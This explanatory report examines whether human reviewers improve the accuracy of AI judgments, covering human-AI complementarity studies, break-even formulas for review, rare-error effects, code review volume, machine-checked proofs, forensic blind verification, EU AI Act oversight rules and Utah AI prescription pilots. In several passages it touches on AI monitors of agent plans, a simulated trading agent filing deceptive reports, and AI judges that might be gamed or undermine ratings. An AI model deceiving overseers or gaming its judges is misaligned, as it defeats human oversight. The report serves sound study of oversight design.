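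Shi and colleagues tested these patterns by writing them into instructions for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, which decided from the text of each question who should answer. Its choices scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They raised the score by about five points on the deceptive-message task and lowered it by seven points on cultural knowledge. The patterns people find by reading old disagreements evidently don't predict new ones well.

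In the new disagreements over one group of robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused only two that people would have allowed. People also refused 15 harmless tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused one that people accepted. People simply had a lower threshold for refusing, so instructing Sonnet to be stricter might achieve much the same result as adding human judgments. Gemini already missed fewer of the unsafe tasks that people caught than Sonnet did.

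On reports by a simulated trading agent, by contrast, Sonnet was more cautious than people. It wrongly called deceptive 31 honest reports that people judged correctly, while people made that mistake on two reports that Sonnet judged correctly. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed. People were more accurate overall, but an investigator might accept 31 false alarms to catch four more deceptions.

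Some human corrections depend even less on insight. On the cultural questions, judges marked each of several statements true or false, and exactly one was true in 93% of cases. When Sonnet marked more than one statement true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. Telling Sonnet in the instructions how many true statements to expect could remove many of these errors without human help.

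### A person or a second model

The argument for using three paid raters rather than Gemini as a second opinion on Sonnet's verdicts is that people's errors correlate less with a model's (0.41) than the two models' errors correlate with each other (0.60). Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall, but on seven of the eight datasets people correctly judged more of the items that Sonnet got wrong. An oracle choosing between Sonnet and people would have scored 79.1% on the test items, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between Sonnet and Gemini.

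Guessing can also lower the correlation, so it matters more who was right when people or Gemini disagreed with Sonnet. In cases where only one side was right, people were right about 45% of the time against Sonnet, and Gemini was right about 44% of the time against Sonnet, according to the study's figures. There were one and a half times as many such cases with people as with Gemini, but people were no more likely to be right in each. Shi and colleagues don't report results for a router that chooses between Sonnet and Gemini, which is the comparison a buyer would want.

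Adding more and more models isn't a way out either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study from Apple, found that a panel of nine language models was worth about as much as two independent judges. Cleverer ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If n equally good judges have errors that correlate at r, they are worth

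n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. At r = 0.60, two judges are worth 1.25 and an unlimited number only 1.67. At r = 0.41, two are worth 1.42.

By this rough measure, a person is a somewhat better second judge than another model of the same accuracy, and the advantage of adding a different kind of judge is larger when the panel already includes several models. But the formula assumes equal accuracy, and in the study by Xu and colleagues, people scored 19 points below GPT-5-mini.

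### Lay raters, modest models and hard tasks

Both studies recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, from a pool with experience judging AI output. None took part as experts in the subject. A specialist might correct many more errors on graduate-level science or a long record of an agent's work, but these results can't show how many.

Some people counted as "unaided" may have had help. Xu and colleagues let people use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Shi and colleagues forbade outside help on the robot task, but most of the other instructions they checked didn't clearly say whether people could search the web, and nobody knows what raters did. Anyone who asked a chatbot would have scored higher and made more of the same mistakes as a chatbot. Unaided human judgment may therefore be less accurate, and more independent of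 AI, than the figures suggest.

The choice of tasks has the opposite effect. A funding proposal for the second study, Manifund's *Human AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm*, included a plan to use tasks on which people and AI each score below 70%. Shi and colleagues then rejected several datasets because models did too well. On one that involved finding flaws hidden in code, the screening model scored 95.8%, so people could have corrected at most 4.2% of its answers. Choosing hard tasks is a sensible way to study complementarity, because combining judgments can add little when one source is nearly perfect. But the 12.7% opportunity was therefore measured on tasks that are hard for current models, which would make up a smaller share of an ordinary reviewer's workload.

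The models in these studies, GPT-5-mini, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were not their makers' strongest, and much more capable systems are now in use. It is unknown whether people would still catch a useful share of a stronger model's errors, and neither study gives much reason to expect that they would.

The negative findings are more believable because the team had a strong incentive to find a gain. Rishub Jain, who led both of these studies and the fact-checking study, has based a career on the idea that people and machines do better together, yet the team reported that its routers and its assistance mostly failed. Other groups can't easily check the details because Shi and colleagues have not released the human ratings.

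### The case for continuing

Jain and another former Google employee, Joshua Jacob, set up the nonprofit Sampura Research in 2026 to pursue this work, with about $11 million in grants and pledges. They want to build better "judges", meaning any person, AI system or combination that assesses how an AI has behaved. In a job advertisement, *Founding Member of Technical Staff*, the group argues that because today's judges are flawed, a model can learn during training to satisfy the judge without doing what people wanted, and a judge can miss signs of misalignment during testing. The group expects both problems to get worse, and harder to see, as models improve.

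The founders argue for keeping people involved partly because few researchers have looked hard for what humans could add. Most research in the field replaces human judges with language models because experiments are then cheaper and faster. The founders expect people to have strengths that complement AI's for many years, and they see oversight by trusted humans as a layer of defence whose errors are unrelated to the machine's. They plan to compare human, AI and combined judges on a public leaderboard, and they accept that AI alone may be best.

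The neglect is real, and the two studies cover a tiny part of what one could try. But the claim that people and models make unrelated errors is too strong. Their errors are clearly related, at 0.41, and both kinds of assistance made them overlap more. An independent layer of defence would need people who haven't seen the machine's answer, and the founders' own data suggest that lay raters in that position correct just over a third of the machine's errors.

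Some of Jain's colleagues at Google DeepMind doubted the plan from the start, discouraged by the small gain in fact-checking. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) notes that AI may already be better than people at finding weaknesses in models, and that its lead could grow. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, objects to general benchmarks. She points out that regulators approve a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient, and asks what a safety benchmark measures if it isn't tied to a specific use.

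Her objection fits the results well. People were the better judges of robot tasks but poor judges of bias, and a single average over eight datasets hides both facts. Her objection also suggests a more modest use for the leaderboard. An organisation could use it to decide which source to trust for each kind of task, even if no router ever beats the better source.

A reader of the founders' announcement raised a different problem. Reasonable people disagree about some of the behaviour the founders want to judge, such as cultural bias or unhealthy dependence on an AI companion. A leaderboard needs an answer key, and whoever writes it decides those disputes in advance. Researchers who then tune their judges to climb the leaderboard could match the key without judging any better, which is the same failure the group hopes to prevent in AI models. The reader also doubted that better judges would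 favour safety in particular, since a method that works on ordinary tasks too would also help companies build more capable systems.

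## Where human review adds no accuracy

On the safety tasks, routing between people and the better-matched model gained about one point overall. As models improve, reviewers can begin to lower accuracy even if their own skill stays the same, because there are fewer errors for them to correct and more right answers that they might change to wrong ones.

### The break-even point

Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Then

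net gain = e·c − (1 − e)·f

The table applies this to 1,000 cases and a reviewer who corrects half of the errors and spoils 2% of the right answers.

| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain | Highest f that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 16 | +84 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 25 | 19 | +6 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 5 | about 20 | −15 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | about 20 | −19.5 | 0.05% |

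Setting the gain to zero gives the error rate at which review stops paying:

break-even error rate = f / (c + f)

For this reviewer it is 3.8%. A machine that errs less often than that is more accurate without the reviewer.

The volunteers in the 2024 face-matching study corrected about 55% of the simulated algorithm's errors and changed about 7% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, their review would raise accuracy only if the algorithm erred on more than about 11% of the pairs. It erred on 5%, so their review lowered accuracy.

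In practice, c and f change as the machine improves. Its remaining errors are probably harder to spot, which lowers c, and reviewers who come to trust it overrule it less, which lowers f. For review to keep adding accuracy, f has to fall much faster than c. When the error rate drops from 10% to 1%, the highest ratio of f to c at which review breaks even falls by a factor of 11. Reducing f that much relative to c would be hard, since people overruled a face algorithm that had made no errors.

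### Nearly perfect machines and reviewers who repeat the answer

On 180 of the simple factual questions that Xu and colleagues set aside, GPT-5-mini got three wrong, while people's majority votes got 33 wrong. A reviewer who corrected all three errors would raise accuracy only if they changed no more than two of the other 177 answers from right to wrong.

A reviewer who accepts every answer has c = 0 and f = 0, so the review takes time but changes no answers. A reviewer who works independently also adds no accuracy if the machine's rating already contains all the useful information in the reviewer's (the case dH = r·dM in the signal model).

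It is hard to tell from the outside whether human review is adding accuracy. If a machine is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves 99% of its answers may have checked each one carefully or looked at none of them.

### Errors too rare to hold attention

Just as people have trouble with rare mismatches in face matching, they miss a larger share of targets in visual searches when targets are rare. In the classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

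The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. Earlier research consistently found this change of threshold, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could still tell targets from everything else about as well.

If the aim is only accuracy, a reviewer should object less readily when the machine's errors are rarer. A reviewer who sets this threshold ideally will not make a very accurate machine's results worse, but will hardly improve them. In the signal model, the reviewer in the table has a sensitivity of about 2.05 for telling the machine's errors from its right answers. With the best possible threshold for a machine that errs on 1% of cases, this reviewer would spoil only about one right answer in 1,800 but correct only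 11% of the errors, raising accuracy by about six cases in 10,000. With a machine that errs on 20% of cases, the same reviewer could raise accuracy by about 920 cases in 10,000.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. This matters for the break-even point because someone who drifts off and approves by default corrects fewer errors and changes fewer right answers to wrong ones, in the same proportion. Such lapses shrink the gain from review but can't turn it into a loss.

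The effect of rarity also depends on whether reviewers get feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which rarity made people miss more mismatches only when they were told how accurate they were. People who review AI output often get no feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. But in some experiments where people sorted items one at a time without feedback, they began to include milder examples of a category as clear ones became rare. A safety reviewer who drifted this way would start flagging harmless answers, raising f when there is least room for it to rise. Three recent studies of more realistic search tasks found no reliable drift of this kind.

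Real errors may also be much rarer than the ones in these experiments. The meta-analysis counted a target as rare if it appeared in 1% to 30% of cases, but cancers in screening and weapons in luggage appear in well under 1%.

### More output than people can read

Everything so far assumes that the reviewer looks at each case. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this held at one software company, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer.

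The company roughly met its target after ten months. By then, its volume of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold from early 2025, but its number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, which at the higher volume meant that about nine times as many went without one. AI review made up for the decline, rising from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

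The human reviews that remained were less likely to include comments. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and handled the extra load by approving about twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but reviewers also had more to read each time, since the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

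None of this produced a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The missing human reviews may have seldom caught anything, or the AI reviewers, which arrived at the same time, may have caught the same errors. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Because the company never withdrew human review at random, nobody can say how much accuracy the lost reviews added.

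Public code shows a similar but less clear-cut pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI software projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A second person formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI authorship, but less than 30% of the changes from people who run fleets of AI agents. Only about 50% of these people's changes were reviewed even before such agents came into use, so the agents explain only part of the gap. AI-written changes in general also got less review than others, but weighting the figures by contributor removed that difference.

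### Work the reviewer cannot judge

Even with enough time to read an answer, a reviewer can be unable to tell whether it is right. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves a reviewer less to check.

In mathematics, a computer can now do the checking. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days, and nobody could follow an argument at that speed.

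In a formal proof, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that computers generally do the checking, so people don't have to. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checker went through the whole proof in under half an hour.

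The day after the release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
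4. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

People therefore had to judge only the statement, which is far shorter than the proof but still needs careful reading. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, whereas Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The false version is a well-formed statement in Lean, though no proof of it could pass.

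A valid proof of the wrong statement is a more realistic danger. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries.

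Some statements are also too long to check comfortably. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. Reviewers again have too much output to check, though much less than in the proof.

Machine checking can replace human reading where people can state exactly what they want, as with some properties of software. For most oversight tasks, nobody can write such a statement. There is no formal definition of a deceptive message or an unsafe plan, for example, that a computer could use to check a model's verdict, so people still have to review these cases.

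### Reasons to keep reviewers anyway

Organisations may want more than average accuracy from their reviewers. Jain and colleagues argue that people's values keep changing, and that AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. This is a good reason to consult people, but not necessarily to have a person review each case. One paid reviewer is a small and possibly unusual sample of the public, and a model might predict the majority view better. Jain and colleagues accept that human input may shift to other tasks, such as training and testing AI judges and writing the rules they apply.

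Their argument from trust is stronger. An AI judge might learn to undermine the rating process, and as Xu and colleagues point out, it might share blind spots with the model it judges. People can be dishonest too, but institutions have long experience guarding against that. An ordinary accuracy test won't measure the value of the protection human review offers, because the test contains few or none of the failures that human review guards against.

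Much of the benefit of human review can come from the unlikely case in which the AI judge fails. As a rough example, suppose an AI judge normally catches 95% of harmful actions, and a person who makes independent errors catches 40%. Adding the person normally raises the total to 97%, a gain of two points. If the AI judge had a fault that made it miss everything, the person would add 40 points. With a 5% chance of such a fault, the expected gain is about four points, and half of it comes from the fault, which the accuracy test never included.

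This protection works only if the person judges without seeing the AI's verdict and can recognise the harmful actions in question. A reviewer can distrust the AI and still be unable to judge its work. A reviewer who objects to 40% of harmful actions and 40% of harmless ones is doing no better than chance. A second AI from another developer might cost less than a human reviewer, but it could fail on the same cases as the first.

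### When one disaster outweighs many false alarms

The break-even formula counts a missed disaster and a needless delay as one error each. If a missed error does as much damage as k spoiled answers, review is worthwhile when

k·e·c > (1 − e)·f

For the reviewer in the table, k must be at least 4 if the machine errs on 1% of cases, and about 400 if it errs on one in 10,000. Many real decisions meet even the higher figure. For example, delaying the deletion of old backups by an hour does almost no harm, while deleting the only good copy could ruin a company. Review can therefore be sensible even where it clearly lowers average accuracy.

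However, the argument holds only if the reviewer's mistakes do little harm. A reviewer who approves a plan that the machine had rightly blocked causes the disaster the review was supposed to prevent. The argument also requires that c not fall when errors are rare, which is when people miss the largest share of them. If rarity cut c from 50% to 10% and left f unchanged, the required k would rise from 400 to 2,000.

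As with the robot tasks, an organisation could also make the machine stricter. The reviewer is then worth having only if they catch dangerous cases that the stricter machine would still miss, or catch the same cases it would but raise fewer false alarms.

### Responsibility and false assurance

A person who signs a decision can explain it, apologise for it or lose a job over it without being more accurate than the machine. The law sometimes requires human oversight too. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, including by overriding or stopping them. The article itself does not require the combined judgment to be more accurate than either alone, although Jain and colleagues consider this complementarity a requirement for effective oversight under it.

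*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Workload is part of the problem. Green points out that overseers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Green argues that besides wasting the overseer's time, such policies give officials and the public a false sense of security about algorithms that deserve more suspicion. They also let agencies and vendors escape responsibility, because the low-level employee who approved the decision can be blamed for a bad outcome.

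False confidence in reviewers can raise the number of errors even if they never overturn a correct answer. Suppose an agency will tolerate a final error rate of 1% and believes that its reviewers correct half of the machine's errors. It will accept a machine that errs on 2% of cases. If the reviewers really correct only a tenth of the errors, the final rate is 1.8%. If the agency had planned without reviewers, it would have required a machine that errs on no more than 1% of cases.

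This harm arises only when the promise of review changes what an agency is willing to deploy. An agency that would have used the same machine anyway loses only the reviewers' time. But the promise plausibly matters often, because "a human makes the final decision" is a natural answer to public worries about an algorithm.

Jain and colleagues accept much of the same premise. They write that if AI alone consistently outperforms human-AI teams, there is "little rationale" for keeping people in most decisions, and they want research into ways to make people useful. Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all, present evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win approval in a democratic public review before adopting it.

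That standard is hard to meet. Even the MASAI breast-screening trial could not have shown that the radiologists made the AI more accurate, because it had no AI-only group.

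## How to design human review of a model that keeps improving

An organisation that wants evidence that its human oversight works has to collect that evidence itself, and collect it again whenever the model changes. The findings so far suggest this procedure for tasks where somebody can eventually establish the right answer:

1. Test the people and the model separately on the same cases with known answers, one kind of task at a time. Shi and colleagues' raters beat Claude Sonnet on household robot tasks, although Sonnet was ahead overall.
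2. Plant errors among the cases, because a good model makes too few of its own to show whether reviewers catch them.
3. Choose reviewers by their test scores. Passport staff with years of experience were no better than students at picking faces from lists.
4. Have reviewers record an answer and a confidence rating before they see the machine's answer, because averaging and routing both need an unaided judgment.
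5. Combine the two judgments by a fixed rule, chosen on one set of cases and checked on another. When radiologists decided for themselves when to overrule an AI on knee scans, they were right only 46% of the time.
6. Judge any assistance by how accurate people are on the cases the model gets wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, showing people candidate answers cut that figure sharply, while overall accuracy hardly moved.
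7. Repeat the test with every new model. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target", because a display that had helped their raters stopped helping a few experiments later.

The fixed rule should let a reviewer stop the process when they notice something the tests never covered, such as a corrupted file. The organisation can log these interventions and score them later like any other judgment.

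### Planting errors and reusing answers

If a model errs on 1% of cases, a test of 1,000 ordinary cases contains about 10 errors. A reviewer who catches five of them might have a true catch rate between about 20% and 80%. If the testers planted 100 errors and the reviewer caught half, the range would narrow to between 40% and 60%. Airports already plant test cases, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

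Planted errors should resemble the model's own. Several of the face-matching studies assigned machine errors without regard to the faces, which made many of the errors easy to spot. It is better to plant real errors that somebody caught later, though these are probably easier to spot than the ones nobody has caught yet.

Planted errors should also be rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are uncommon, so an afternoon's test in which half the cases contain errors will overstate how well reviewers do at work. Spreading the planted errors over several weeks of ordinary cases avoids this.

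Plain accuracy on such a mixture would exaggerate the value of review, because the mixture contains a larger share of errors than the model's real output. Designers should use the planted errors only to measure how often the reviewer catches errors, and the cases the model got right to measure how often the reviewer spoils good answers. The break-even formula then combines these two rates with the model's real error rate.

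An organisation can reuse people's unaided answers when it tests a new model, because those answers don't depend on the model. It can run the new model on the old cases and compare its answers with the stored human ones at almost no cost. This doesn't work with answers that people gave after seeing the old model's output, or with cases that have leaked into the new model's training data. If the reviewers' job is to check the model's own writing or plans, people have to judge the new model's output afresh.

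### The same reviewers with two models

In an invented example, a monitoring model and a team of reviewers judge whether an AI agent's plans are safe. On a test of 1,000 plans, the reviewers alone are right on 750, the first monitoring model on 800, and the model that replaces it a year later on 940. Under the fixed rule, a plan goes to the reviewers if the model's confidence is below a set cut-off. Otherwise the model's answer counts.

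| | First model, all plans | First model, plans sent to people | Second model, all plans | Second model, plans sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 670 | 70 | 735 | 45 |
| Only people right | 80 | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| Only model right | 130 | 30 | 205 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 120 | 50 | 45 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 100 |

With the first model, the reviewers are right on 120 of the 200 plans they receive and the model is right on 100, so routing raises overall accuracy from 80% to 82%. With the second model, the reviewers are right on 55 of the 100 plans they receive and the model is right on 70, so routing lowers overall accuracy from 94% to 92.5%.

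The reviewers' skill has not changed. A manager who tracks only the whole system's accuracy will see it rise from 82% to 92.5% and may well credit the reviewers. The manager would see the loss only by comparing the system's accuracy with that of the second model alone.

The test is just large enough to show both effects. Only plans that one side judges correctly and the other gets wrong affect the comparison, and the uncertainty in the gain or loss is roughly twice the square root of the number of such plans. The gain with the first model is therefore 20 plans, give or take 18, and the loss with the second is 15, give or take 12. With a fifth as many plans, the gain with the first model would have been 4, give or take 8, and the designer couldn't have told whether there was a gain at all.

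One response is to lower the confidence cut-off for sending plans to people. Suppose the model had especially low confidence on 20 of the 100 plans, and that among these, only the people were right on five and only the model was right on three. Sending those 20 to people would get two more plans right, but eight disagreements are far too few to base a rule on, so the designer would first have to collect more low-confidence plans. Another option is to find better reviewers, since those accurate enough to help the first model may not be accurate enough to help the second.

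If neither works, the model's answer should be final in every case, unless one kind of error is much more harmful than the other. Suppose eight of the reviewers' ten corrections blocked unsafe plans that the model had allowed, while 20 of the 25 mistakes they introduced blocked harmless plans and the other five released unsafe ones. The designer could then let reviewers block plans the model has allowed, but not release plans it has blocked. Compared with the model alone, this would stop eight more unsafe plans and block 20 more harmless ones, or 2.5 harmless plans for each unsafe one.

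Accuracy is 92.8%, still lower than the model's own. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for plans that could wipe a company's servers, unless a stricter setting of the model would stop the same eight plans with fewer false alarms.

### How forensic laboratories protect a second opinion

In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Other examiners who knew the first examiner's conclusion confirmed it, and the FBI arrested Mayfield. Spanish police then traced the print to another man.

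Blind verification, in which a second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing the first one's conclusion, is meant to prevent this. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. They declared a match for 0.1% of the pairs from different people and wrongly ruled out 7.5% of the true matches. Several examiners had judged the same pairs separately, and comparing their decisions showed that a blind second opinion would have caught all the false matches and most of the missed ones.

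Catching all the false matches is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were very few to catch. The result also depends on the second examiner being blind to what the first one found. If a laboratory sends only matches for verification, the second examiner can guess the first one's finding, so the laboratory has to send some non-matches too.

Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which a single examiner sees information. A face examiner who follows it describes the crime scene image and its flaws before opening the suspect's photograph. Otherwise the examiner might notice a scar in the photograph and then imagine it in the blurred crime scene image. Next, the examiner compares the two faces and records a conclusion before seeing potentially biasing information, such as an algorithm's score. The examiner may then revise the conclusion but must log the change and the reason.

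The evidence for this order comes mostly from experiments that did not use it. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match years earlier. They told the experts that the prints were from the Mayfield case, and four of the five changed their conclusions.

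Five people is a tiny sample, but a larger study by Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) more closely resembles reviewing AI output. They slipped computer-generated lists of similar fingerprints into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied where the matching print appeared. The examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list, even when the matching print was further down. Listing candidates in random order is a simple remedy.

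These studies show that context can sway experts, but not how much accuracy a laboratory gains by adopting the whole procedure. That is harder to test because nobody knows the truth in most real cases. Hiding relevant information can also do harm. For example, an examiner should know that two photographs were taken 15 years apart. Sequential unmasking deals with this by giving relevant facts early and delaying the rest.

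A tool for reviewing AI output could use the same order. The reviewer would rate the case alone, rate it again after seeing the evidence the machine found, and see the machine's verdict last or not at all. Evidence without a verdict was the most promising display in the fact-checking study. Keeping both ratings lets the designer test which one works better in the fixed rule.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on a machine's errors if they had to commit to an answer first. But the time-pressure study of face matching showed that committing first doesn't make people good at deciding when to change their minds. The main benefit of recording the first answer is that the machine's verdict can't change it.

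### Two people who both know there was a match

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires double verification for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a database for a face caught on camera. The rule doesn't cover passport gates, which only check that travellers are who they say they are. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may act on an identification only if at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

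*Article 14* makes a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement doesn't apply if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are obvious users of such systems, so the exception could remove the protection where it matters most.

The rule isn't in force yet either. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives its start date as 2 December 2027. The European Union postponed it from 2 August 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the rule was due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

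"Separately" presumably means that the two people can't settle on an answer together. The wording doesn't stop both of them from knowing that the system found a match, and they will normally know it, because they are there to confirm matches. The volunteers in Howard and colleagues' face-matching experiment were in a similar position when they saw a "same" label. They accepted 25% of the different-person pairs and 72% of the same-person pairs. The second reviewer's value depends on how far the two people's errors overlap:

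| Correlation between the two reviewers' errors | False matches both accept | True matches both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 62% |
| 1 | 25% | 72% |

If two reviewers made independent errors, the second would stop about three quarters of the false matches that the first accepts. If their errors correlated at 0.5, the second would stop only about three eighths. Requiring both to agree also means rejecting more true matches. That trade-off may be right when a false match could lead to an arrest, but the law fixes it without any measurement.

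Hiding the machine's answer would help, though not completely, because both reviewers would still be looking at the same blurred image of the same lookalike. An organisation could mix in pairs the system had rejected, so that a pair's arrival in the queue doesn't reveal the machine's answer, and collect both ratings before showing anyone the similarity score. It could also define "competence" as a minimum score on a face-matching test.

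### What Utah's first 100 patients can show

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI app issues first prescriptions for acne. The app scans the patient's face from five angles and asks about medical history. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app handles only mild to moderate acne, with topical treatments, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement of the technology.

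ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a program that reduces human review in stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

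A hundred cases are enough to expose a bad system, but they say little about rare errors. The table gives the chance that an error appears at least once:

| How often the error occurs | In 100 patients | In 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

When an error never appears in n cases, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Zero serious adverse events in 100 patients is therefore compatible with a rate of 3%, and zero in 500 with 0.6%. The company sensibly chose acne partly because it considers the treatment low-risk, but this choice also means that an app that makes poor decisions could get through the first stage without seriously harming anyone.

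The agreement target is loose for the same reason. If physicians would agree with the app on 93% of patients in the long run, the app would still have a 29% chance of matching them on at least 95 of the first 100. If they would agree on 90%, the chance would be about 6%.

How the company counts agreement also matters. Another company, Doctronic, has been running a Utah pilot in which an AI renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. A commentary reposted by Human Progress says that at least one of two physicians agreed in 97% of these cases. If 91% is the average for a single physician, both must have agreed in about 85%. These reviews would then meet a 95% target if only one physician has to agree, but miss it if both must agree or if the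 target applies to the single-physician average.

The Utah Department of Commerce set a stricter schedule for another pilot, with 250 cases reviewed in advance at over 98% agreement and 1,000 reviewed afterwards at over 99%. Even if a particular error never appears in 250 cases, that only rules out rates of that error above about 1.2%.

High agreement could also mean that the physicians are deferring to the app, since they see its prescription before they approve it. A better test would have them choose a treatment from the photographs and medical history first, then compare it with the app's. The company could also check that the physicians are still reviewing prescriptions carefully by adding a few deliberately wrong ones to their queue, with a safeguard to keep these from reaching patients.

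In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), written before the acne pilot began, the advocacy group Public Citizen objects to the move towards sampling, warning that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This is true, but continuous review is worth having only if physicians correct more prescriptions than they make worse, or if their corrections matter more than their mistakes. Data from the first 500 patients could provide some evidence on this.

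Sampling can't protect every individual patient. Approval in advance can stop a bad prescription, while a 10% sample leaves 90% of prescriptions unexamined unless someone reports a problem. If the app made ten serious errors in 10,000 prescriptions, the sample would have about a 65% chance of including at least one. Sampling may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be a poor way to oversee prescriptions for drugs where a rare error can kill.

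A new version of the app could make different errors from the version the physicians checked. After a major update, the app should therefore go back to the first stage, or at least be tested on a fixed set of old cases and planted errors.

### Where there is no reliable answer key

Every step of the procedure requires knowing the right answers, and tests with reliable answers are scarce. Shi and colleagues considered more than 40 collections of safety-related questions and kept eight. They often rejected a collection because its answers came from a language model whose judgment nobody had validated.

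Without an answer key, an organisation can measure only how often people and the model agree. If they agree on 900 of 1,000 cases, they might both be right on all 900, or they might be right on 600 and make the same mistake on the other 300. The second case is dangerous, and more agreement data from the same two judges won't rule it out.

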